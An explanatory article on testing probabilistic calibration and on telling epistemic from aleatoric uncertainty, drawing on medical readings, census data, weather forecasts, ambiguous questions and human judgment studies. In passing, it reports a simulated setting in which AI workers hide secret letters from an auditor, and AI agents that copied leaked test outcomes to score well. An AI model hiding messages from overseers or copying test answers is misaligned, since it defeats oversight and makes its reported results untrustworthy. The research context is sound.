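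But the test can't show whether the spread is right. The second-order predictions "certainly 50%" and "0% or 100%, equally likely" both pass on ambiguous scans and on clear-cut ones, because the observed frequency is 50% in every case. Hoarau also restates the condition as a requirement that the prediction's variance equal the average squared distance between its possible values and the observed frequency. This holds for any variance, as long as the prediction's average is correct. The test therefore detects some faulty second-order predictions, but passing it is no evidence that a model can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

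Instead of a full distribution, a forecaster can also give a set of possible chances, such as "between 40% and 60%". In the version Ahdritz and colleagues define, the set should contain the true chance for a given share of the cases in a group, such as 95%. With one outcome per case, a tester can check little more than whether the group's average is compatible with the set. Pairs of outcomes allow a stronger test. If every scan in a group has a true chance between 40% and 60%, two doctors should disagree on at least 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of them. If only 95% of scans have to be in the range, they should still disagree on at least 45.6%. A disagreement rate of 32% over many scans would show that the stated range is too narrow.

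Deriving a good range from the data takes more outcomes per scan. For the scans at 20% and 80%, the moment-based method of Ahdritz and colleagues gives a 95% range of 50% plus or minus 30 × 20^(1/k) percentage points, where k is the number of outcomes per scan, if the moments are known exactly. With pairs, the margin is 134 points, as before. With ten outcomes per scan, it is about 40 points, so the range runs from about 10% to 90%.

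### Outcomes that happen only once

A scan can provide repeated outcomes if two doctors read it, but a patient's death is a single outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that many health outcomes happen once per patient by definition, and that their method doesn't apply to these outcomes. They regard this as a limit of the task and not just of their method, because the single-outcome argument applies to any test of cases that the predictor can't tell apart.

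Two doctors' predictions of whether a patient will die are not repeated outcomes. Comparing their answers measures how much doctors disagree, not how likely the patient is to die. Doctors might all predict survival for a patient whose real chance of surviving is 60%, or disagree about a patient whose fate is already certain.

A better response is to define the case by a fixed description, as in the working definition of true chance. Two different 60-year-old smokers then provide two outcomes of the case "aged 60 and smokes", as long as the tester draws them at random from everyone who fits. She can use such outcomes to estimate the chance given that description and compare a forecast with it.

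When a patient's record is long and detailed, no other patient may match it. Bengs and colleagues point out that the usual solution in machine learning is to assume that similar cases have similar chances of an outcome. This assumption is often reasonable, and nobody could learn much from medical records without it. But any estimate of how much uncertainty is aleatoric then depends on the assumption, which can't be fully checked with only one outcome per patient.

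Some processes are easy to repeat. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can ask the large model the same question many times, so she can make k, the number of answers per question, as large as her budget allows.

### Doctors who think alike

The calculations with pairs assume that each doctor's verdict is an independent draw from one true chance, but real doctors may have trained together or follow the same guidelines. Suppose the true chance is 50% for every scan, but for 30% of the scans the second doctor has the same habits as the first and always gives the same verdict. The pairs will disagree on 0.7 × 50% = 35% of the scans, not 50%. The tester will calculate an aleatoric part of 0.175 and an epistemic part of 0.075, although the epistemic part should be zero.

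*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models this kind of similarity. It sorts experts into groups whose members share the random influences on their verdicts, so one expert's opinion helps predict what another in the group would have said about the same image. The experiments include 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images. If experts are similar in this way, a tester who treats two of them as independent will overestimate epistemic uncertainty.

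Careful sampling can prevent much of this. If the tester draws each doctor separately and at random from one large population, and the doctors don't confer, their verdicts on a scan are independent, and the chance that each says "cast" equals the share of that population who would say it. This is true even if many of the doctors trained together. The problem arises when the tester draws doctors in clusters, for example by having two colleagues at the local hospital read each scan.

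Sampling doctors at random doesn't explain why they disagree. Perhaps half of them always order a cast in doubtful cases, the other half never do, and none would change their mind on a second reading. Pairs of doctors would still disagree on half of the doubtful scans, and the tester would call the uncertainty aleatoric. That is correct if the model has to predict the verdict of an unknown doctor. But if the doctor's name can be given to the model, the same uncertainty is epistemic, because the name would determine the verdict.

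## How can calibration on chance events be tested?

A tester who knows the true chance of an event can compare it directly with a forecast, without observing any outcomes. She can calculate that chance if she builds the process herself. For other processes she needs a substitute, such as frequencies in a large population, an estimate of how common each answer is, or the predictions of a better forecaster. A recurring problem with these tests is that a forecaster can do badly just because he doesn't know how the process works.

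### Calculated chances

Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that, when two fair dice are rolled, at least one shows 5 or 6. This happens unless both dice show 4 or less, so the true chance is 1 − (4/6)² = 20/36, or 55.6%. If he says 50%, the tester can see immediately that he is 5.6 points too low.

Finding the same error by rolling the dice would take much longer. After n rolls, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.556 × 0.444/n). For a gap of 5.6 points to equal two standard errors, she needs about 320 rolls. Even then, she has only about a 50% chance of seeing a gap that large, because random variation is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it.

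*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, gave intuitive probabilities for dice events. The test set had 480 events with known true probabilities. Knowing the true probabilities also lets a tester distinguish accuracy from coherence. A forecaster who gives 50% to "the higher die shows at least 5" and 50% to "both dice show 4 or less" is coherent, since the two add up to 100%, but both probabilities are wrong.

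The weakness of dice questions is that the answer, such as 20/36, can be calculated from the description of the dice, so a forecaster who says 50% has failed to work it out. A language model that can write and run a short program could get every dice question right and still be poor at judging the chance of rain. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an earlier benchmark, which states all the probabilities in the question and asks the model to combine them, tests probabilistic reasoning and not the model's own uncertainty about an outcome.

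### Simulated cases with a hidden rule

Dai and colleagues instead hide the rule from the forecaster. They simulate peer review, corporate defaults and secret messages between AI systems, and describe each case in a short memo. Because they wrote the simulation, they can calculate the exact chance of the outcome given the information in the memo.

In the secret-message cases, an AI worker files reports under names that include 16 random letters. Half the time, it hides a secret letter in the name, at a position that depends on the type of report. For an error report, this is the 13th letter. In one memo about an error report, the auditor knows only that the secret letter is between a and h, and the 13th letter of the name is h. If the worker hid the secret letter, the chance of seeing an h there was 1/8. If it didn't, the chance was 1/26. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the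 chance that the worker hid the letter is

$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = 76.5\%.$$

If the 13th letter had been outside the range from a to h, the chance would have been zero.

The memo doesn't mention the rule about positions. A forecaster who never discovers it could say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated, because half the workers hide a letter. Her forecasts would still be far from the calculated chances, entirely because she didn't know the rule. So that the models could learn the rules, Dai and colleagues showed them example memos with their outcomes.

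They measure the distance between the calculated chance p and the stated probability q with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. It plays the same role for the logarithmic score as the forecast error (q − p)² does for the Brier score. If the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 21% gives a divergence of about 0.2, and a forecast of 13% gives about 0.4.

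The study tested eight general language models and eight specialised "decision models", with 25 example memos each. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the calculated chances in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two settings.

More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the average divergence for a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna may have relied too heavily on a small sample, since only about 12 of 50 submissions would have been accepted. But Dai and colleagues also report that its response to examples varied a lot across settings and repeated runs.

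Luna's good result without examples is also hard to interpret. With no examples, a model has to treat the simulated committee like a real one. The simulation accepts a paper if its weighted quality score plus a random adjustment reaches 11.5, unless the paper has a serious flaw. A model that gave the correct probabilities for real committees could still do badly on this test if those committees don't follow the same rule.

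Another advantage of scoring against calculated chances is that looking up the outcomes doesn't help. Dai and colleagues gave some AI agents access to the test outcomes. The agents could reach perfect accuracy by copying them, which would also have improved an ordinary Brier score. But the same agents' decisions were on average worse than the best possible when judged by the calculated chances.

### Census records

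Nobody can calculate the chances for most processes that people care about, because those processes are not simulations. A tester can still choose a large population in which the known facts about a person don't determine the outcome. For example, two 50-year-old men with the same job and education may have very different incomes, so a good forecaster has to assign many income forecasts probabilities well below 100%.

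Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested calibration on chance events using the American Community Survey, which covers about 3.2 million people. They argued that ordinary question sets can't show whether a model's probabilities reflect uncertainty due to chance. An accurate model should be nearly certain on questions with definite answers, so a habit of giving extreme probabilities can be mistaken for knowledge.

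One study tested 17 models on five tasks: predicting a person's income, employment, public health coverage and travel time to work, and whether the person had changed address. For income, the prompt said that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018 and listed ten facts about them. The model then had to say whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Cruz and colleagues obtained each probability in two ways. In the first, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with two answers, labeled A and B, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. In the second, they asked the model to state the probability directly, and it output a number between 0 and 1.

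The table shows calibration error on the income task for some of the models. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, and an *instruction-tuned* model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. The last two rows are ordinary statistical models that the researchers fitted to 1.5 million census records.

| Model | Multiple choice | Stated number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 |
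| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.00 | – |

In the multiple-choice version, base models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. For example, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22 points. The further training changed the probabilities but not how well the model ranked people by income.

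About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000. Predicting 37% for everyone would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.23. In the multiple-choice version, five of the nine instruction-tuned models had worse Brier scores than this, even though their predictions distinguished higher earners from lower earners.

Asking for a number improved calibration for most instruction-tuned models across the five tasks but made ranking slightly worse. The results for base models were mixed. At least one model was very well calibrated on each task, but the model varied by task, so a user couldn't have known in advance which one to trust.

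Cruz and colleagues also varied how many facts they gave the model about each person. They started with only race and place of birth and added two facts at a time. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the instruction-tuned version's probabilities always varied much more from person to person, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version. Race and place of birth don't predict income well enough to justify many extreme forecasts.

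These models are old, so their calibration errors are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the same model can appear calibrated or badly overconfident about the same people, depending on how the tester asks for the probability.

### Not knowing the base rate

A census test compares forecasts with frequencies in a particular population, so a model can fail because it lacks information about that population. Suppose a model gives three groups of people a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the true frequencies are 40%, 60% and 80%. The model ranks the groups correctly and gets the differences between them right. Its calibration error is 0.20 because it underestimates how common high incomes are, which is a fact that can be looked up.

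Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found this pattern in many other populations, using 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the calibration curves lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, so the model's probabilities were too low or too high for everyone. They conclude that the models often identify which facts matter but have trouble matching the overall frequency of the outcome.

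This finding casts doubt on whether a high calibration error in such a test shows a poor understanding of chance. Ren and colleagues also took their probabilities from multiple-choice answers. That method had worked worse for instruction-tuned models in the census study, so the calibration errors they measured may be larger than if they had asked the models for a number.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) also suggests that models hold more information than their raw probabilities express. GPT-4o classified Florida voters by race or ethnicity from their names. Its probabilities were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a standard method based on census tables. The researcher then trained a simple classifier on labels that a language model had assigned to a sample of voters. The classifier's error was only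 0.03, even though the training labels were not the voters' true categories.

Models do much better when the tester gives them information about the population. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity tests. On two of the benchmarks, the models saw descriptions and success rates for all the other agents. The calibration errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Estimating an overall success rate is easier than predicting one person's income, but the other agents' results also removed most of the doubt about the base rate.

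A tester can't find the true chance for any one person in the census, even if she supplies the base rate. The boosted decision trees were almost perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.13, so the average outcome noise, given the ten facts, is at most about 0.13. It could be lower if the trees missed patterns that a better model would find.

Calibration over the whole population can also hide errors for particular groups. In the census study, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B rated Black people's probability of having a high income 17 points lower, on average, than that of Asian people who were equally likely to have one. Cruz and colleagues chose this model as one of the two worst cases, and most of the others showed no difference that large.

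### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have the advantage of seeing the outcome soon after each forecast. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s, so there is a long record of professional forecasts of chance events.

In the classic study, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler compared several years of rain forecasts in Chicago with what happened. The observed frequencies were close to the stated probabilities along most of the scale. For example, it rained on roughly 30% of the occasions when forecasters said 30%.

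Feedback probably explains a good part of the forecasters' success, as Kadane and Lichtenstein's theorems would suggest. A forecaster who learns that it rained on only half the occasions when he said 60% can start saying 50% instead, even if he doesn't know why his forecasts were too high. A model answering the census questions has no chance to make this correction.

Feedback therefore removes much of the base-rate problem, but it also makes good calibration weaker evidence that someone understands the process. Someone who knew nothing about meteorology could be well calibrated by recording how often it rained in each month and using those frequencies as forecasts. As with the X-ray scans, a calibration record also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty in a 60% forecast was due to chance and how much to ignorance.

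### Questions with several acceptable answers

Language models also face uncertainty when a question is ambiguous. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of South Africa?" The answer could be Pretoria, Cape Town or Bloemfontein, depending on which branch of government the user means. If the model can't ask, its uncertainty about the user's meaning is aleatoric.

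A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. This works reasonably well for questions with one right answer, because any variation means some answers are wrong, but it stops working when several answers are right. The table gives the entropy of a model's answers in three invented cases.

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy | Is the model missing knowledge? |
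| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One right answer | Guesses equally among three | 1.58 bits | Yes |
| Three right answers, equally common | Gives each a third of the time | 1.58 bits | No |
| Three right answers, equally common | Always gives the same one | 0 bits | Probably |

*MAQA* (2024) introduced a set of questions that each have several answers. Uncertainty measures lost more of their ability to detect errors on these questions than on AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. The paper suggests that most AmbigQA questions still call for a single answer, so models don't vary their answers much. Neither set originally included probabilities for the acceptable answers, so testers couldn't use them to check a model's full distribution.

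In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) added these distributions to both sets, estimating them from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. They found that existing uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. Their theoretical explanation is similar to the one in the table. If the true distribution puts all its weight on one answer, any spread in a model's answers must reflect the model's error, but if the true distribution is also spread out, the model's spread could reflect either error or knowledge of that distribution.

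*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar problem with measures that group a model's answers by meaning. In one example, the question is how many levels a game has. Both 256 (all the levels) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising) are valid, so a model that gives each answer half the time looks uncertain even if it has complete information about the game.

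The main weakness of these tests is the choice of reference distribution. Suppose 80% of texts that name South Africa's capital give Pretoria. Then 80% is the right probability if the model is forecasting which capital a randomly chosen text gives, but the right probability could be quite different if it is forecasting which branch of government the user has in mind. A model that knows all three capitals but not how often writers mention each one would score poorly, even though it isn't missing any facts about South Africa.

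Some researchers avoid the reference distribution by asking the model to reword the question in several ways that make its meaning clear. Azizi's method, for example, generates five rewordings and samples ten answers to each. Variation among the answers to one rewording counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the extra variation between rewordings counts as aleatoric. In his tests, the aleatoric estimate was only weakly related to human labels of ambiguity. A randomly chosen ambiguous question had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unambiguous one 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

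Ignorance can distort these estimates in either direction. Suppose a model interprets "capital" as possibly referring to the seat of any of three branches of government, but places all three in Pretoria. Its answers don't vary, so the method finds no ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the spread of possible meanings instead of answers. If each meaning has exactly one answer and no two meanings share an answer, the answers add no information beyond the meanings. Otherwise, the answers can be misleading.

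The right answer may also be missing from the model's answers. Azizi sampled 50 answers from the model Qwen3-8B to each of his test questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For 63% of the questions, none of the 50 matched the reference answer, so no method of weighting them could have given the correct answer any probability.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method tends to give ambiguous questions higher uncertainty scores than unambiguous ones across several models, including GPT-5.4-mini, although the size of the difference varies. But sorting questions correctly is easier than being calibrated, because a method could give every ambiguous question a higher score and still be wrong about how likely the user is to intend each possible meaning.

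### A larger model as the reference

Ordinary text contains both kinds of uncertainty at almost every word. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues illustrate this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives "Finland" a 5% probability. The low probability is a warning, because the sentence has a correct ending, "Sweden", that the model hasn't learned. If the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" a 5% probability, the low probability is not a problem, because the sentence could also have ended with "landscapes" or "cities".

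Nobody knows the true probability of each next word, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They looked for places where a small model was uncertain about the next word. If the larger model was nearly certain there, the word was predictable, so they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. In a passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the two models' predictions differed strongly for the name of his doctoral supervisor.

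They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activity. They made sure that a probe couldn't succeed using only the small model's uncertainty or the previous word. The probes were almost perfect on Wikipedia articles and worked well on computer code and foreign-language text that weren't in their training data.

The researchers also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They put a possible answer in the prompt and checked whether the small model repeated it, similar to how Johnson and colleagues showed a model another person's response. A model that has just read that Vänern is in Sweden should become much more confident in "Sweden", but one that has just read that Sweden has beautiful landscapes should still consider other endings. This method did better than simple measures of uncertainty with LLaMA models but failed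 with Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever they had read.

A larger model is an imperfect reference because it hasn't learned every fact either. If neither model has learned who supervised Oppenheimer, both are uncertain about the name, and the method doesn't label the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a still larger model. That would identify more of the epistemic uncertainty, but it could never show that the rest was due to chance. The probes also test only whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart, not whether the small model's probabilities are right.

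Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, try to estimate how much of the error in predicting text better models could still remove. A language model's average loss, which is its logarithmic score on the next word or word fragment, splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{reducible}}.$$

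Here p is the true distribution of the next word given the preceding text, and q is the model's prediction. The irreducible part is aleatoric, and the reducible part is the same divergence that Dai and colleagues calculated exactly for their simulated cases. For natural text, this divergence has to be estimated.

Adjusting the probabilities of 45 publicly available models to improve their calibration reduced their loss by less than 0.34%, so the models were already very well calibrated. But a well-calibrated model can still have much left to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model which ignores the preceding text and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency would also be perfectly calibrated.

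To separate the two parts of the loss, they fit a curve to the losses of models of different sizes. The curve falls towards a floor as models grow, and they treat this floor as the irreducible part. Their main estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), but they also consider values from 0.260 to 0.334.

This range makes a large difference for a good model. If a model has a loss of 0.40, its reducible loss is 0.083 by the main estimate but could be anywhere from 0.066 to 0.140. The uncertainty grows relative to the reducible loss as models approach the floor, which is when a tester most needs to know how much ignorance is left. A floor estimated from model size could also include loss caused by knowledge missing from every model's training data, since making a model larger wouldn't supply that knowledge.

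Comparing several models of the same size doesn't solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that such models share errors, so their disagreement reflects only part of the reducible loss. They estimate that disagreement captures a larger share in larger models, but the estimate depends on the same uncertain floor.

### Training on ambiguity and on ignorance

If a model represented both kinds of uncertainty in the same way, a developer could use ambiguous questions to train it to recognise when it lacks knowledge. This would be useful because questions that a strong model gets wrong are becoming hard to find, while ambiguous and unanswerable ones are easy to write.

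Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested this idea in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained probes to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The training questions were easy, so the model made very few mistakes on them, and an ordinary probe became overconfident on hard questions.

The researchers tried two ways of reducing the model's knowledge while training the probe. *Dropout* randomly disables parts of the model, and *unlearning* trains the model to do worse on chosen questions. They then used each probe on the original model. For comparison, they trained other probes to recognise ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They tested all the probes on difficult science and mathematics questions in 12 settings, which combined three models, two question sets and two versions of the probe.

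The averages in the table are unweighted means over the 12 settings. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Training for the probe | Settings where the Brier score improved | Average Brier score | Correct answer ranked higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions only | – | 0.46 | 59% |
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 0.32 | 59% |
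| Unlearning | 10 of 12 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Ambiguous questions | 8 of 12 | 0.37 | 55% |

Training on ambiguous questions improved the Brier score nearly as much on average as unlearning did, so Hager and colleagues' description of it as ineffective seems too strong for that measure. But the probes trained on ambiguity were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so their scores seem to have improved mainly because they became less confident about everything. This would also explain why all four failures occurred with Phi-4, the most accurate of the three models, for which a general drop in confidence was least needed.

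The comparison also changed two things besides the kind of uncertainty. The ambiguous questions came from Wikipedia topics, while the other training questions were half science, like the test, and half common sense. The probes trained on ambiguity learned to predict whether a question was ambiguous rather than whether the model's answer was correct. Either difference could account for some of the gap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that models represent ambiguity and ignorance differently.

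## Do people judge probabilities differently when they see an event as knowable or as random?

People tend to give more extreme probabilities, closer to 0% or 100%, when an event seems knowable than when it seems random. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) provides the theory behind this finding. It starts with the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan where US intelligence thought Osama bin Laden was living. President Obama later put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. This uncertainty was epistemic because bin Laden was either there or he wasn't. Obama also knew that the raid could fail through bad luck, as some of his predecessors' operations had. This uncertainty was largely aleatoric because the same raid might have succeeded on one night and failed on another.

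Fox and Ülkümen think that most people have notions of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and can apply both to the same event. Someone might know a great deal about the Norwegian and Swedish soccer teams, be sure that Norway's is slightly better, and still give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a match between them. If she is equally sure that France is slightly larger than Spain, she should give that a probability of nearly 100%, because the countries' sizes, unlike the result of the match, don't depend on chance.

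Even young children seem to make the distinction. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2006) in which children aged four to six placed trays under coloured doors to predict whether a block from a bag would be orange or green. Most children put a tray under each door when the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but most chose a single door when she had drawn it and kept it hidden. Adults also treat the two situations differently, preferring to guess the roll of a die or the result of a soccer match before it happens rather than afterwards. This fits with how reluctant people are to answer questions about a covered coin.

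### "I'm 80% sure" and "there's an 80% chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, looked for the distinction in ordinary English by collecting 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the New York Times. Speakers used "sure", "confident" or "certain" in 37% of them, and "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability" in the rest. The proportion depended on what the speaker was talking about.

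| Kind of statement | Share using "sure", "confident" or "certain" |
| --- | --- |
| About the past | 55% |
| About the present | 54% |
| About the future | 29% |
| Rests on intuition, or gives no basis | 49% |
| Rests on trends or facts | 21% |
| Rests on calculation or logic | 6% |

In a second study, 154 students chose whether "sure" or "chance" sounded more natural for events such as getting good grades or the existence of intelligent life on other planets. They chose "sure" more often for events they rated as more knowable, and "chance" more often for events they rated as more random. These effects were small, two or three percentage points per point on a seven-point scale. Whether the event concerned the student's own life affected the choice about as much as moving from one end of the knowability scale to the other.

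So the wording might instead reflect whether people locate the uncertainty in themselves or in the outside world. Løhre and Teigen have argued for a similar explanation by comparing "I am certain" with "it is certain". Ülkümen and colleagues accept that their data may support other explanations too.

The wording can also change which evidence people rely on when they judge a probability. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. The students read how strong their own impression of the cap was and how often Tom wore one. Some then completed "I am __% sure" and others "I'd say there is a __% chance". The strength of the impression had more effect on the "sure" group's answers, and Tom's habits had more effect on the "chance" group's. The two groups' average answers didn't differ reliably.

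### Measuring how knowable an event seems

The researchers measure these perceptions with the **Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale** (EARS). People rate how much they agree with ten statements about an event, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements describe the event as knowable (for example, it becomes more predictable with more knowledge or skill), and others describe it as random (for example, it "has an element of randomness").

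Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, reverse the scores for the randomness statements and average the scores for all ten statements into one knowability rating. This is convenient but conflicts somewhat with a theory of two independent dimensions. Someone who thinks a football game is both very knowable and very random gets a rating near the middle, and so does someone who thinks it is neither. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that analysing the two sets of statements separately made no important difference in their first three main studies.

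### The experiments on extremity

In a small initial demonstration, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans for the probability that one professional team would beat another on a certain date. Some fans read only about that game, while others also read the dates of two more games between the same teams, which was meant to make them think of the game as one of many. Fans who read about the single game gave the Chicago Bulls a 72% chance of beating the Detroit Pistons, while the other group gave them 63%. The single-game group's forecasts were also more extreme for two other pairs of teams. But on a short version of the rating scale, the groups did not differ reliably in how knowable they thought basketball was, so the demonstration doesn't show that perceived knowability caused the effect.

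Four larger studies followed. The table shows how far the average judgment was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Study | People recruited | More knowable vs. more random | Knowability ratings | Distance from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 college basketball fans | Top vs. bottom quarter of ratings | 5.0 vs. 2.8 | 29 vs. 18 |
| 2 | 205 online workers | Sizes of oceans vs. a soccer match | 6.4 vs. 2.4 | 36 vs. 10 |
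| 3 | 199 online workers | A year's average temperature vs. one day's | 5.0 vs. 4.4 | 30 vs. 25 |
| 4 | 100 students | Pattern-seeking vs. guessing beforehand | 4.4 vs. 4.3 | 21 vs. 18 |

In the first study, the fans forecast 28 games from the first round of the 2015 college tournament. The organisers rank the teams, so every fan had the same public guide to their strength. For the same game, each extra point of knowability went with a forecast 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. Of the quarter of responses with the highest knowability ratings, 16% claimed complete certainty, compared with almost none in the lowest quarter. But the fans rated the games after forecasting them, so some may have called a game knowable to be consistent with a bold forecast.

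The second study used 12 questions from 12 different subjects, including geography, house prices, films and sport. The more knowable people thought a subject was, the more extreme their judgments were, with a correlation of 0.91 across subjects. One question per subject is weak evidence, but three subjects came out in the same order in a follow-up that asked 16 questions about each. Ronis and Yates had found a similar contrast in 1987, when people claimed complete certainty for 25% of their trivia answers but only 1.3% of their basketball forecasts.

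A subject can also produce extreme judgments because its questions are lopsided, such as a very strong team playing a very weak one. To allow for this, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of each option, giving 100 to the stronger one, and fitted the formula

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{\text{strength of A}}{\text{strength of B}}\right)^k,$$

where p is the judged probability of A and k measures how strongly a person responds to a difference in strength. If A gets 100 and B gets 50, a person with k = 1 gives A odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With k = 2 the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. In the second study, k was about four times as large for the most knowable subject as for the least.

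This comparison has a weakness, because "strength" means different things in different subjects. Someone who is sure that one ocean is larger than another has no doubt left about the answer, but someone who is sure that one team is stronger can still doubt that it will win. Good reasoning alone would therefore produce a higher k for oceans, even in someone with no general tendency to give more extreme probabilities for knowable things.

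The third study kept the measure of strength the same. People judged which of two US cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on an arbitrary day of that year. The estimates of k were 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. For a city rated twice as warm as another, these give probabilities of 82% and 74%. But the right answers differ here as well, since a city that is warmer on average will still be cooler on some days. People who saw a larger difference in knowability between the two tasks also tended to show a larger difference in k, which is stronger evidence, although the correlation was only 0.24.

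Only the fourth study tried to change how people saw the same questions. The students first spent 168 rounds predicting whether an X or an O would appear next. The researchers told half of them to find the pattern and told the other half that a computer was producing the letters at random. Both groups actually saw one block with a pattern and one without. All the students then judged which of two cities would be warmer on the coming July 1. Those who had looked for patterns gave judgments 2.9 points more extreme, and their k was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the others.

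This is the most direct test of cause and effect, but the result is fragile. The difference in extremity had a p-value of 0.035 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The two groups' overall knowability ratings also didn't differ reliably, although the guessing group rated the weather questions as more random.

### What happened to accuracy

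People who saw events as more knowable were not reliably better or worse at picking the right outcome. Their Brier scores were slightly worse in all three studies that allowed the comparison, but not by enough to rule out chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues then used Murphy's formula to split the scores into terms, including calibration, where lower is better, and resolution, where higher is better.

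| Study and quarter of knowability ratings | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, lowest | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Study 1, highest | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| Study 2, lowest | 0.228 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Study 2, highest | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| Study 4, lowest | 0.203 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Study 4, highest | 0.223 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

They conclude that seeing an event as knowable makes calibration worse but resolution better, and that the two effects roughly cancel. The gain in resolution is doubtful. Resolution depends on how well a forecaster's groups separate likely events from unlikely ones, not on the numbers she attaches to the groups. If she starts saying 80% about exactly the games she used to call 65%, the games in the group are the same and so is her resolution. (A wider spread can help a little when the analyst uses broad bins,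 because it may separate forecasts that used to share one.)

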